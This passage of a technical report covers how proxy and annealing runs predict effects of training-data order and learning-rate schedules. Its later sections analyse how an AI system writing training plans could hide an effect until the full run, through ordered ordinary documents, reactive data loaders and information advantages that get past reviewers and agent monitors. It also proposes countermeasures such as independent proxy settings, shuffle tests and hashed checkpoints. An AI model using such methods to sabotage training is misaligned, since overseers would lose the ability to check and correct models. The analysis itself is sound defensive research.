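
The same extra weight therefore helped or hurt depending on when the model received it. All the runs used the same starting parameters and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the result would vary from another starting point. The experiment also measured the formation of one mechanism, not the finished model's general quality.

A proxy run that stopped at step 1,500 would show neither the delay nor the speed-up, because no induction heads would have formed yet. If the tester instead compressed the plan into fewer steps, a late intervention would happen in the early period and could appear harmful even though it would have helped in the full run.

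A proxy's small size may be less of a problem here than its short run. Induction heads form early in pretraining in models of very different sizes, provided they have at least two layers and several attention heads. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also gives evidence of stages that small and large models share. A small proxy that trains for long enough may therefore pass through the same basic stages as the full run, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that the same data often helps both small and large models. However, measurements of brackets and repeated phrases in tiny models provide little evidence about abilities that only large models acquire.

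### Early data that helps only after later training

A proxy run can also stop too soon by leaving out a whole phase of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a second dataset and then fine-tuned them on a third. They varied how much of the second dataset they included in pretraining.

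One set of runs post-trained 135-million-parameter models on music text until they stopped improving, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Early exposure to the music text made almost no difference to the loss on music after post-training, but after the chemistry fine-tuning, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less of the music text.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, so the researchers repeated the test with a fixed amount, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the loss on music worse after post-training but better after fine-tuning. Someone who measured the loss only after post-training would have concluded that early placement was harmful. Feng and colleagues say that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as more music text moved into pretraining. The best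 split probably depends on how much a developer values performance before fine-tuning.

Their explanation uses another two-layer linear network, in which each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's strength, so a feature with zero strength in both layers can never grow. Without early exposure, the network never forms features specific to the second dataset, and post-training has to alter features that other tasks share. Later fine-tuning overwrites those shared features. Early exposure creates separate features that fine-tuning doesn't change. Real networks don't start with features at exactly zero, so they should be able to form new ones late, but more slowly.

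The effect did not always carry over to larger models. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure again improved the trade-off between remembering the second dataset and learning the third when the second dataset was music or a modern mixture of instruction data. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure improved the trade-off at 135 million parameters but not noticeably at 1 billion. Replaying a little web text during post-training also helped the small model more than the large one.

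A measurement on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is consistent with the main result. When the model was fine-tuned on chemistry, it forgot instruction examples that were already familiar before post-training about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones that had a similar loss after post-training. This is only a correlation, and the familiar examples may differ in other ways.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour more directly. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. The safety data included refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks. The models trained only on safe text until the safety data was added.

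With ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through training onward complied least with harmful requests, both before and after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after the models were also fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, when starting at 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues recommend starting between 20% and 60%, but the results they describe after maths fine-tuning favour starting at 0% or 20%. Testing before that fine-tuning could therefore have overstated the benefit of starting at 60%.

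The text generation method also mattered. With a method that discards continuations the model itself associates with harmful content, starting the safety data from the beginning of training was best. An earlier start also means more safety data, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. The data was openly about safety, so the experiment doesn't show that the order of ordinary-looking documents can change a model's dispositions.

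Adding a later training phase to a proxy run can take little compute. In one of Feng and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter experiments, the ranking of the training methods after 6% of the planned fine-tuning tokens held to the end. Briefly fine-tuning each proxy model at the end could therefore have revealed the benefit of early exposure.

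## Short annealing runs from a real checkpoint

Once a large model is partly trained, developers can test data on the model itself. They copy a checkpoint several times and train each copy briefly on different candidate data while the learning rate falls to zero. These runs use realistic learning rates and include the end of the schedule, unlike the proxy runs at very low learning rates that Wang and colleagues recommend for ranking datasets.

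Decaying the learning rate before comparing runs can change the result. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several peak learning rates. A rate of 0.0006 gave a lower loss than 0.0003 until well after 200 billion tokens, when the order reversed. The researchers then took the 300-billion-token checkpoints from runs at four peak rates and trained each further while decaying the learning rate to zero. The final training losses were nearly equal, so a proxy run stopped before the decay would have shown differences that annealing almost removed.

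### How Meta and the Allen Institute used them

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early version of this method. Meta tested small, specialised datasets on an 8-billion-parameter model that was halfway through training. Each test lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This took less compute than running scaling experiments for every small dataset.

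The Allen Institute for AI used shorter runs, which it called microanneals, to choose maths data for OLMo 2. The starting point was the 7-billion-parameter model after about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. Most runs mixed maths and web text in roughly equal parts, and all lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. The team scored the results on 200 questions from GSM8K:

| Maths data | Total tokens | Score |
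|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before annealing) | – | 28.5 |
| Small maths set, 35% of the mixture | 0.58 billion | 63.5 |
| Same set, 12% of the mixture | 1.72 billion | 61.0 |
| Two copies of the set | 0.80 billion | 66.0 |
| Four copies of the set | 1.57 billion | 65.0 |
| School problems with answers in code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 |
| Similar problems rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 billion | 65.5 |

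Walsh and colleagues concluded that a small share of maths was enough, that some repetition helped and that rewriting could help dramatically. They put the rewritten problems in the final mixture and repeated the maths data in the longer versions of that mixture. The evidence for rewriting is strong, even though the rewritten run was twice as long. The evidence on repetition is weak because the test has only 200 questions, which gives a score near 65 a standard error of about 3.4 points, too large to reliably distinguish one copy of the data from two or four.

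These comparisons also lacked a control that annealed on web text alone. In a separate 50-billion-token run, annealing on the ordinary pretraining mixture raised the average score on multiple-choice benchmarks from 69.6 to 74.0, but lowered the maths score slightly, to 27.0. The large maths gains therefore came from the data. On other subjects, a tester who compared a microanneal only with the original checkpoint could mistake the effect of the learning-rate decay for an effect of the data.

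*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the institute's next models, describes a more systematic version. The standard microanneal mixed 5 billion candidate tokens with 5 billion tokens of web text, and the control used 10 billion tokens of web text. The team tested 25 maths sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

Microanneals also exposed side effects. A set of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. The team kept the questions. In another test, adding the markers that separate turns in a chat made the model print those markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. The team removed the markers from the mid-training data.

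The team then used promising sources in longer integration tests. In each of five rounds, it annealed a model on a complete 100-billion-token mixture, fine-tuned the model on instructions and tested it again.

### What a short anneal preserves and leaves out

A short annealing run can start from a checkpoint of the planned model at full size, so it keeps what the model has already learned. It trains on the data planned for late in training while the learning rate falls. A small proxy trained from scratch may lack the abilities needed to learn from that data.

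A standard microanneal can roughly preserve another useful quantity, the summed learning rate on the candidate data. The final Olmo 3 mixture contained 5.6 billion tokens from a synthetic maths dataset called CraneMath, about as many candidate tokens as a microanneal uses. If both runs start at the same learning rate, decay it linearly to zero and spread the maths evenly, the average learning rate on the maths is the same, so the sums are similar.

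However, the maths fills half of each batch in the microanneal and about 6% in the full phase, which has ten times as many steps. Souly and colleagues found that packing poisoned examples into fewer batches made a backdoor harder to learn, so a backdoor could form in the full phase but not in a microanneal. The microanneal also contains less ordinary text to compete with the candidate data, which could exaggerate other effects.

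A more basic gap is that comparing the copies can't reveal the effects of early data, because they all inherit the same ones. A short anneal also does little to erase those effects. By the weighted-average formula for AdamW, a 50-billion-token anneal of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model replaces less than 4% of the average, assuming its learning rate starts where pretraining left it. To test data placed a fifth of the way through a run, a developer would have to branch there and train through the remaining four-fifths.

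The test must also copy the timing of the learning-rate decay. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that changing only this timing can change which data plan works best. Meta's dataset tests annealed for 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as the final anneal of its 405-billion-parameter model. Success in such a test would be weak evidence that a dataset helps when added only during that final anneal.

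Post-training can change the result again, so a gain before it need not lead to an equal gain afterwards. Between the first and third rounds of integration tests for *Olmo 3*, the average score rose by 1.0 point before instruction tuning but by only 0.1 after it. By the fifth round, the total gains were 3.4 points before tuning and 2.1 after. The two averages cover different tests, so the sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable.

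### Longer anneals can reverse the ranking

The clearest warning about very short anneals comes from tests of the same data at several anneal lengths. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens and annealed it for between 2.1 and 75 billion tokens. It used a mix of 10% new data and 90% ordinary data, and compared each run with an equally long run on ordinary data alone.

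For medical knowledge, web text rephrased by a language model did better in short runs, but ordinary web text selected by a quality filter overtook it in longer ones. The researchers suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive to keep helping. Two kinds of synthetic maths data showed a similar but weaker reversal.

One proposal is to fit a curve to results from several run lengths instead of trusting a single result. Suppose the gain from n billion tokens of a source is a · n^b, with a = 2 and b = 0.2 for source A, and a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 for source B. At 1 billion tokens, A's gain is 2 and B's is 1.5. B overtakes A at about 2.6 billion tokens, and by 10 billion its gain is 4.7, compared with 3.2 for A. A single short test would favour A, but tests at two lengths could show that B improves faster.

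Real curves are less certain than this example. Ostapenko and colleagues used one random seed for each new data source, and their longest run with rephrased medical text was half as long as their longest run overall. Still, the Olmo 3 team also saw a large effect of run length. Five billion tokens of CraneCode, a synthetic coding dataset, raised the score on the coding test HumanEval by 5.0 points, while 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5.

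Benchmark format can mislead testers too. When Ostapenko and colleagues added MMLU-style questions to unrelated Wikipedia articles, the model did much better on multiple-choice medical questions. The gain disappeared when they scored the probability of each answer's full text instead, so the model had apparently learned the format of the test without learning more medicine.

### Comparing test branches with released models

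Results from Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model allow a rough check of a short checkpoint test against a longer production run. Li and colleagues made two branches from the same checkpoint and decayed both for 50,000 steps. At the model's usual batch size, that is about 200 billion tokens per branch, half as many as the production decay. Only one branch's mixture included instruction data, at 7%. The team also released two finished models, one trained with instruction data during decay and one without.

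The table shows how many points the instruction data added in each comparison:

| Benchmark | Test branches | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +16.8 | +23.2 |
| GSM8K | +16.1 | +15.6 |
| HumanEval | +6.1 | +6.7 |
| HellaSwag | −5.4 | +18.1 |

The test predicted the results well on most benchmarks, including three not shown here, but it got the direction of the effect wrong on HellaSwag. The longer decay may explain this, or the released model may have used different instruction data. Both sets of models came from the same project, so this is a favourable case for prediction.

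Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, tested rankings more directly. They took a mixture-of-experts model trained on 2 trillion tokens and made four copies. Each copy trained on 5 billion tokens from one domain, such as maths or code. To imitate a mixture, they added the copies' changes to the original parameters in the chosen proportions:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ αₖ (θₖ − θ_base)

Here αₖ is the share of domain k. They then ran 12 mixtures through the full 200-billion-token mid-training phase. The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.92 for the overall score, and category scores ranged from 0.72 for language to 0.98 for knowledge. A correlation of 0.92 corresponds to ordering about 88% of pairs of mixtures correctly.

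However, this method forecasts the effects of fixed mixtures, not data order. The separate copies never train on one another's domains, so merging them leaves out second-order interactions, which are the lowest-order effects that depend on data order at a fixed learning rate. Both the short and full runs also used a constant learning rate, and the full runs imitated annealing by averaging checkpoints. The results therefore support starting from a real checkpoint but don't test how late data interacts with a falling learning rate.

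### Choosing the checkpoint and allowing for noise

Developers often have to test data before the final checkpoint exists. The Olmo 3 team developed its mid-training mixture on earlier checkpoints while pretraining continued. This saves time, but the best data may change as the model learns.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes 10,000-step continuations from checkpoints 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a training run. At later checkpoints, the most useful data shifted towards material that models normally learn later. A test on a half-trained model could therefore favour data that the finished model no longer needs.

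By contrast, Wang, Tian and colleagues found almost the same best mixture when they repeated their search halfway through mid-training. But this was only 100 billion tokens later, about 5% of the model's earlier training, and they compared broad domains rather than text learned at different stages. The best decay timing may also be fairly stable. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the best decay length for an abrupt switch to maths stayed the same at earlier checkpoints of the mixture-of-experts model, and also when code replaced the maths data.

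The result of a single anneal can be noisy, even from the right checkpoint. The Olmo 3 team ran mid-training twice on its 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, then averaged the two models. On a variant of GSM8K, the averaged model beat one run by about 5 points and the other by about 2, so the two runs differed by about 3 points. Detecting small differences between candidate datasets therefore takes repeated runs, preferably with different data orders.

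### Which proxy can detect which effect

The table compares checkpoint anneals with the other kinds of proxy run. The last column shows whether each kind could reveal an effect that appears only in the full-sized model.

| Proxy run | Early placement | Late placement | Decay timing | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Only the initial effect | No | No | Only if full-sized |
| Rescaled | Yes, but may exaggerate it | Roughly | Roughly | Only if full-sized |
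| Matched timescale | Yes, for average loss | Yes, for average loss | Probably | Only if full-sized |
| Very low learning rate | Barely | Poorly, and may favour the wrong order | Poorly | No |
| Checkpoint anneal | Not before the checkpoint | Yes | Yes, after the checkpoint | Yes, if taken from the full-sized model |

A developer could use a small matched-timescale run to study early data and a checkpoint anneal to study late data. Both tests could still miss an effect that appears only when the data comes early and the model is large. They could also miss an effect that depends on how early and late data interact in a large model, unless the checkpoint was already trained on the relevant early data.

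### What the tests cost

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameter count times token count. Annealing from a checkpoint doesn't change the parameter count, so the anneal's share of the full run's compute is close to its share of the tokens.

| Test | Tokens in test | Tokens in full run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average OLMo 2 microanneal | 6.8 billion | 4.05 trillion | 0.17% |
| Standard Olmo 3 microanneal | 10 billion | 6 trillion | 0.17% |
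| Olmo 3 integration test | 100 billion | 6 trillion | 1.7% |
| MergeMix search | 20 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9% |
| One Bilibili test branch | 200 billion | 2.8 trillion | 7% |
| One FineMath continuation | 21 billion | 221 billion | 9.5% |
| Six anneal lengths for one data source | 147 billion | 1.34 trillion | 11% |

The last row uses the lengths that Ostapenko and colleagues tested. Leaving out the two longest runs would cut the compute to about 2.5%, but those runs give the best evidence of which source keeps improving.

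Meta's tests used far less compute relative to its largest model. Annealing the 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens takes about 0.005% of the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter model. The same anneal on the large model would take about 0.26%.

Among the other proxies, a truncated or rescaled run of the full-sized model at a tenth of the full length uses about 10% of the full run's compute. A matched-timescale run with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens uses about 1%. A 125-million-parameter proxy trained at a very low learning rate on 20 tokens per parameter uses about 0.001% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 run.

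Repeated tests can use many tokens in total. The 19 OLMo 2 microanneals together used 3.2% as many tokens as the full run. If the 80 maths microanneals for Olmo 3 all had the standard length, they used about 800 billion tokens, or 13% of the 6-trillion-token budget. The team had enough compute to check the progress of its 7-billion-parameter model with regular anneals, but not its 32-billion-parameter model, so it averaged four checkpoints of the larger model instead.

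These figures also leave out the compute needed to produce the checkpoint. If the main run is already under way, the checkpoint takes no extra compute, but a developer comparing two early data orders has to train a separate checkpoint for each. If the tests start near the end of pretraining, the second checkpoint alone takes almost as much compute as another full run.

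## Could an AI-written training process hide an effect until the full run?

Most of the proxy errors so far have been accidents. An AI system that wrote the data order or the learning-rate schedule could also exploit them deliberately, by placing ordinary-looking documents so that an effect appears in the full run but not in the reviewer's proxy run. No published experiment appears to have demonstrated this. Zhou and Sehwag (2026) found in *RSI Control* that AI agents could often give a hidden property to a small model they were training, but none of the 16 properties they tested involved data order or learning-rate schedules.

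### How much of model training AI systems write

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

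The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

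The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that people still direct most of the work and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

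These figures cover research and development as a whole, so they don't show how many data orders or learning-rate schedules AI writes. Given how much of the work involves Claude, it probably helps write some of them. A person presumably still approves the plan for a large run, but that approval may be based on proxy runs that an AI system also set up.

Anthropic monitors its agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Such monitors may catch an agent that reveals its purpose in its reasoning or its code. They would have much less evidence if the only sign of that purpose were the order of ordinary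 documents in a long list.

### Four conditions for a hidden effect

An effect of this kind has to meet four conditions:

1. Ordinary data can produce it.
2. It depends on the data order or the learning-rate schedule.
3. The reviewer's proxy run understates it.
4. It survives post-training.

Ordinary data can produce broad effects. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into mid-training, the model also became better at predicting papers they had not inserted. Narrow effects, such as a response to one particular trigger, are much harder to produce. Shumailov and colleagues produced one in image classifiers with untampered pictures, but only by repeating some and leaving out others. The language-model backdoors all relied on openly poisoned examples, and no experiment has yet produced such a backdoor from documents that a careful reader would accept.

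The second condition has the most support. Changing the learning-rate schedule reversed which placement of maths data worked best, and putting extra weight on induction tokens sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads depending on when it was applied. But a decaying learning rate can also even out position effects, as it did for the documents that Banaei's team inserted. Most order effects in realistic language models are also small, at a point or two on benchmarks or a few hundredths of a nat.

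A proxy run can miss an effect if its random sample of the training data contains too few of the important documents, or if its learning rate is so low that it suppresses order effects. A small model may also not retain what a large one does, as happened with the malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted.

Proxy runs can also exaggerate an effect, for example when a short run keeps the full run's weight decay or uses a higher peak learning rate. These errors help the reviewer, because an exaggerated effect is easier to see. An author who wanted to hide an effect would therefore need the proxy to understate it, and might need to know the proxy's settings in advance.

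The evidence on the fourth condition is mixed. Banaei and colleagues found that most of the average effect of their inserted documents remained after post-training, and Feng and colleagues found that the benefit of early exposure became visible only after later fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues, however, nearly eliminated a backdoor by training on examples that contradicted it. A developer may weaken an effect this way without knowing it exists, because post-training on a wide range of conversations will contradict some unwanted behaviours by chance.

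Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Broad effects are the easiest to produce with ordinary data, but they are the most likely to show up in standard tests, and post-training is more likely to change them. Narrow effects are easier to miss and may last longer, but nobody has shown how to create one in a language model from ordinary documents alone. The evidence for each condition comes from a different kind of model, and no experiment meets all four.

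### The symmetry objection

If a reviewer can't predict from small runs what the full run will do, the plan's author can't either. An author who sees nothing unusual in a proxy run can't tell whether the plan has no effect or has one that the proxy missed.

Suppose that, of all the plans that look harmless in the reviewer's proxy, a share p would produce the intended effect in the full run. An author who picks one of them blindly succeeds with probability p. Now suppose the author has a forecasting method that selects a share h of the plans that would work and a share f of those that would not. A selected plan then works with probability

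hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

If p is 1 in 1,000, h is 80% and f is 5%, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to only 1.6%. The author would have to cut f to about 0.08% for an even chance. When such effects are rare, most plans selected using even a fairly good forecast do nothing.

This makes success unlikely in any one run, but an author may still try, since they lose little by failing. The documents look ordinary and the finished model behaves normally. At 1.6% per run, an author who could try 20 times would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. Developers don't train their largest models that often, though they may train many smaller ones for public use.

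### An author with more runs

The objection depends on the author and the reviewer having equally little information. An AI system that takes part in much of a company's research may have the results of far more experiments than a reviewer who runs a few proxies. It may also have results from full runs of earlier plans, which are better evidence than any proxy run.

Computing budgets suggest how large the gap could be. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work. If reviewers' proxy runs had to come out of that share, everyone else would have nearly 16 times as much computing power. No single author controls the rest of the budget, but many agents may be able to see the results of the runs that use it.

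An effect that appears only in the full run is absent from every shorter one, so more runs help the AI only if it can infer the effect from a trend across them. This is possible in principle, since annealing runs of several lengths can show that one data source will overtake another. But a reviewer who sees the same runs can fit the same trend.

Reviewers can reduce the AI author's advantage by asking for every experiment behind the plan, including failed ones, and checking the list against compute records. A long run of the full-sized model uses so much compute that it is hard to hide. Small runs are easier to hide, but the author also learns less from them about the full run.

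### Formulas that predict retention

An author might also forecast the full run without training anything. Bergsma and colleagues' formula for the re-evaluation curve predicts fairly well which part of a run the model will retain best. The full run is predictable to that extent, which weakens the symmetry objection.

But the formula covers average loss, not particular behaviours. An author who used it would still have to guess how a given set of ordinary documents would affect the model's behaviour if they were placed in the part of the run that the model retains best.

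The formula is also public, and in some ways it helps the reviewer more, who can use it to match a proxy's optimizer timescale to the full run's and to find the stretch of data to read most closely. Unpublished formulas are a greater concern. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions suggest that an outside reviewer may know less about what drives a modern training run than the AI systems that work on it. A reviewer inside the company would have less of a disadvantage.

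### Fixed orders and reactive data loaders

The symmetry objection is weakest when the training process can react to the model. If the data loader (the program that feeds batches to the model) measures the model's progress during the full run and uses it to choose the next batch, its author doesn't have to forecast how the run will go. Shumailov and colleagues' attacks worked this way, re-ranking examples as training continued.

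With a fixed order, the batch at step t comes from a list π that exists before training:

b(t) = D[π(t)]

Here D is the dataset. A reviewer can read the list, compare parts of it, shuffle it or train another model on it. With a reactive loader, the batch also depends on the current parameters θ(t):

b(t) = f(θ(t), t)

Only the rule f can be inspected beforehand, because there is no list of the data yet. Suppose an honest developer writes a loader that adds more maths whenever the model's progress in maths slows down. A small proxy may slow down sooner than the full-sized model, in which case the two runs will train on different mixtures even though the code is identical. The proxy run tests the rule only under its own conditions, so it doesn't show which data the full run will use.

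Reading the code is of limited help, because a short, sensible rule can produce very different data orders for different models. An agent monitor may not help either, because it can check the agent's action when the agent writes the data loader, but ordinary software chooses the data order during the run.

Even a reactive loader has to find ordinary documents that produce the intended effect. It can use feedback to check its progress only if it measures the intended behaviour, and a reviewer can look for such measurements in the code. If a separate system logs every batch, a reviewer could also replay the loader's choices as a fixed order in a later test, although the full run would already have used that order.

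For pretraining and mid-training, the simplest precaution is to require a fixed data order. This rules out adaptive data selection, which may improve a model. A developer who wants some flexibility could choose data in large blocks and have a separate process shuffle each block before the model trains on it. A fixed order isn't possible in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run.

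### Effects that nobody intended

The symmetry objection doesn't apply to accidental effects, because no one has to foresee them. An accidental effect occurs whenever a plan has a side effect that the tests miss, and a developer who tries thousands of plans has thousands of chances to produce one.

Selecting schedules by their proxy scores makes a hidden effect more likely. If an AI system generates 1,000 data schedules and keeps the one with the best proxy score, the winner will probably be good, but it will also suit the peculiarities of the proxy. If the search measures only average loss and a few benchmarks, other properties of the model can change without affecting the choice. LeDoux raised a similar worry about models that arrange training data for other models.

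Developers have already found accidental effects in individual datasets. In one Olmo 3 annealing test, for example, chat markers ruined the maths score. That problem was obvious once the team ran the test, but a subtler change might not be noticed, particularly if its effect depended on early data in a large model. Neither small proxies nor checkpoint anneals are reliable for detecting effects of that kind.

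An accidental effect is less likely to serve anyone's purpose, and it isn't designed to get past the reviewer's tests, so a second proxy run with different settings has a fair chance of exposing it. An author who is hiding something may choose a training plan that the reviewer's usual tests would miss.

### Choosing the proxy settings independently

Whoever writes a training plan should not choose the proxy run that tests it. Even an honest author tends to pick settings that make the plan look good, because those settings led to the plan. A reviewer should choose the model size, run length and learning rates independently, and not reveal them until the author has submitted the final plan.

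Using proxies that fail in different ways, such as a small matched-timescale run and a checkpoint anneal, also helps. The reviewer can also vary the peak learning rate around its best value. An effect that appears at one rate and vanishes at another is worth investigating, though ordinary plans sometimes produce such effects too.

How reviewers shrink the dataset also matters, because random sampling can remove most copies of anything rare. In at least one proxy run, the reviewer could keep the small, specialised sources whole and cut only the bulk web text. The small sources would then make up a larger share of the data than in the full run, so a positive result would need a follow-up test, but a false alarm does less harm here than a miss.

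### Comparing the planned order with shuffled ones

A reviewer can isolate an order effect by training on the same data in a different order, with the same learning-rate schedule and starting parameters. Any consistent difference between the runs must then come from the order.

The most useful comparison is between the planned data order and versions shuffled only within each stage. Developers have a stated reason for moving from web text to maths, and a complete shuffle would mostly measure the expected effect of that move. They rarely have a reason for the exact order of documents within a stage, so if the planned order produces a different model from the shuffled versions, the process's author should be able to explain why.

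Results vary between random data orders, so comparing the planned order with one shuffled run isn't enough. Suppose the reviewer trains one model on the planned order and 19 on shuffled orders, then measures the same property of each. If the planned order is no different from a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the highest value. A proxy with a thirtieth of the parameters and a thirtieth of the tokens uses about 0.1% of the full run's compute, so all 20 runs would use about 2%.

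The test still needs the right measurements, and a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for has to measure many behaviours. Some will look unusual by chance. With 100 unrelated measurements, the planned order would come out highest on about five. The reviewer could repeat only those five with fresh shuffles, which should rule out most false alarms.

A small proxy may miss the same effects in this test as in any other. The developer can avoid the problem by shuffling the data within each stage of the full run, which removes any deliberate ordering inside the stage whether or not a test would have found it. Shuffling may reduce quality only slightly, since Luo and colleagues gained nothing by sorting only the better text in their imitation of mid-training, though sorting both phases did help.

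The reviewer should supply the random seed, the number from which a program generates the shuffle, because Dahiya and colleagues showed that a corrupted random number generator can pass the standard tests. Shuffling doesn't change which documents are chosen or the stage in which each one appears. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, poisoned examples worked best when shuffled. A reviewer still has to examine the data and test the transitions between stages.

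### Checking which order the run used

Approving a data order is useful only if the full run follows it. One way to check is to have the developer record the plan in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes doing this with hashes, short fingerprints of files. If a single bit of a file changes, its hash changes completely. The developer combines hashes of the data, the batch order and the training method into one final hash and signs it. A reviewer can later ask for any part of the record and check that it matches the signed hash.

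That scheme assumes repeating the training gives exactly the same result. On large computer clusters, small hardware differences usually prevent this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces checks that allow for such differences. The developer gives the reviewer the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the reviewer tests whether training on that data in that order could have produced them.

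One check relies on the fact that a model briefly fits the text it has just seen unusually well. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the developer reports the data order truthfully, memorisation of a piece of data should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. One experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Average memorisation peaked at the expected checkpoint, and the pattern disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a different random order. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and took about 1.3% of the original training compute. The effect was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in a 70-million-parameter one.

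This check can't find data that the developer left out of the report, because the reviewer has no text to test. To find such data, the reviewer can repeat a segment of training from one checkpoint to the next. Let W₀ and W₁ be the reported checkpoints and Ŵ₁ the result of the repeat. The error is

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

If the data, order and learning rates are as reported, the difference should be no larger than the normal variation between repeats. In the experiments, this comparison exposed a segment to which the researchers had added 5% extra data from GitHub.

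Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so the reviewer has to choose which ones to repeat. The 124-million-parameter run had 18 segments. If the developer had altered nine of them, repeating three at random would catch at least one about 90% of the time. If the developer had altered only one, the chance would be 17%. Large changes to a single segment also made the parameters move unusually far between checkpoints, so the reviewer can look for such movement when choosing segments. Both checks could still miss a modest change in a few segments.

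The researchers also propose a way to prevent developers from choosing the order at all. The random seed s comes from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the documents, and r is a number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. Changing any document changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so an author can't arrange documents to suit a particular order. In their version the developer chooses r, but a reviewer who worries about the author could supply r instead, after the dataset is final. The method also works when data arrives in stages, with a new seed for each, provided each stage is large enough that the author can't try seeds until a useful order comes up.

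These tools have limits that matter particularly for order effects. The memorisation check can show whether a document appeared in the right segment, but not where in that segment, and a segment of that 124-million-parameter run contained nearly 500 million tokens. Memorisation also appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Developers often add their curated data at that stage. The method can't detect small additions such as inserted backdoors, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether a misreported learning rate could defeat it. A reviewer should therefore save checkpoints more often during the final stage and take the learning rates from logs that the author can't edit.

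Without checkpoints, a reviewer may still find a rough trace of the data order in the finished model. The re-evaluation curves of Bergsma, Dey and Hestness show that a model's loss on a batch depends partly on when the model trained on that batch. For shuffled data, the reviewer could plot the finished model's loss on each batch in the reported order and check that the loss is lowest where the training settings predict. If the reported order were unrelated to the real one, the curve should be roughly flat. For a curriculum, the reviewer would also have to allow for differences in difficulty between batches, for instance by comparing the losses with those of a model that never trained on the data.

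Bergsma's team used the curves to decide where to place data, so the curves are untested as an audit. The finished model also does little better on early batches than on unseen text. Such a check could probably reveal that a developer had replaced the whole data order, but not that someone had moved a few hundred documents near the start.
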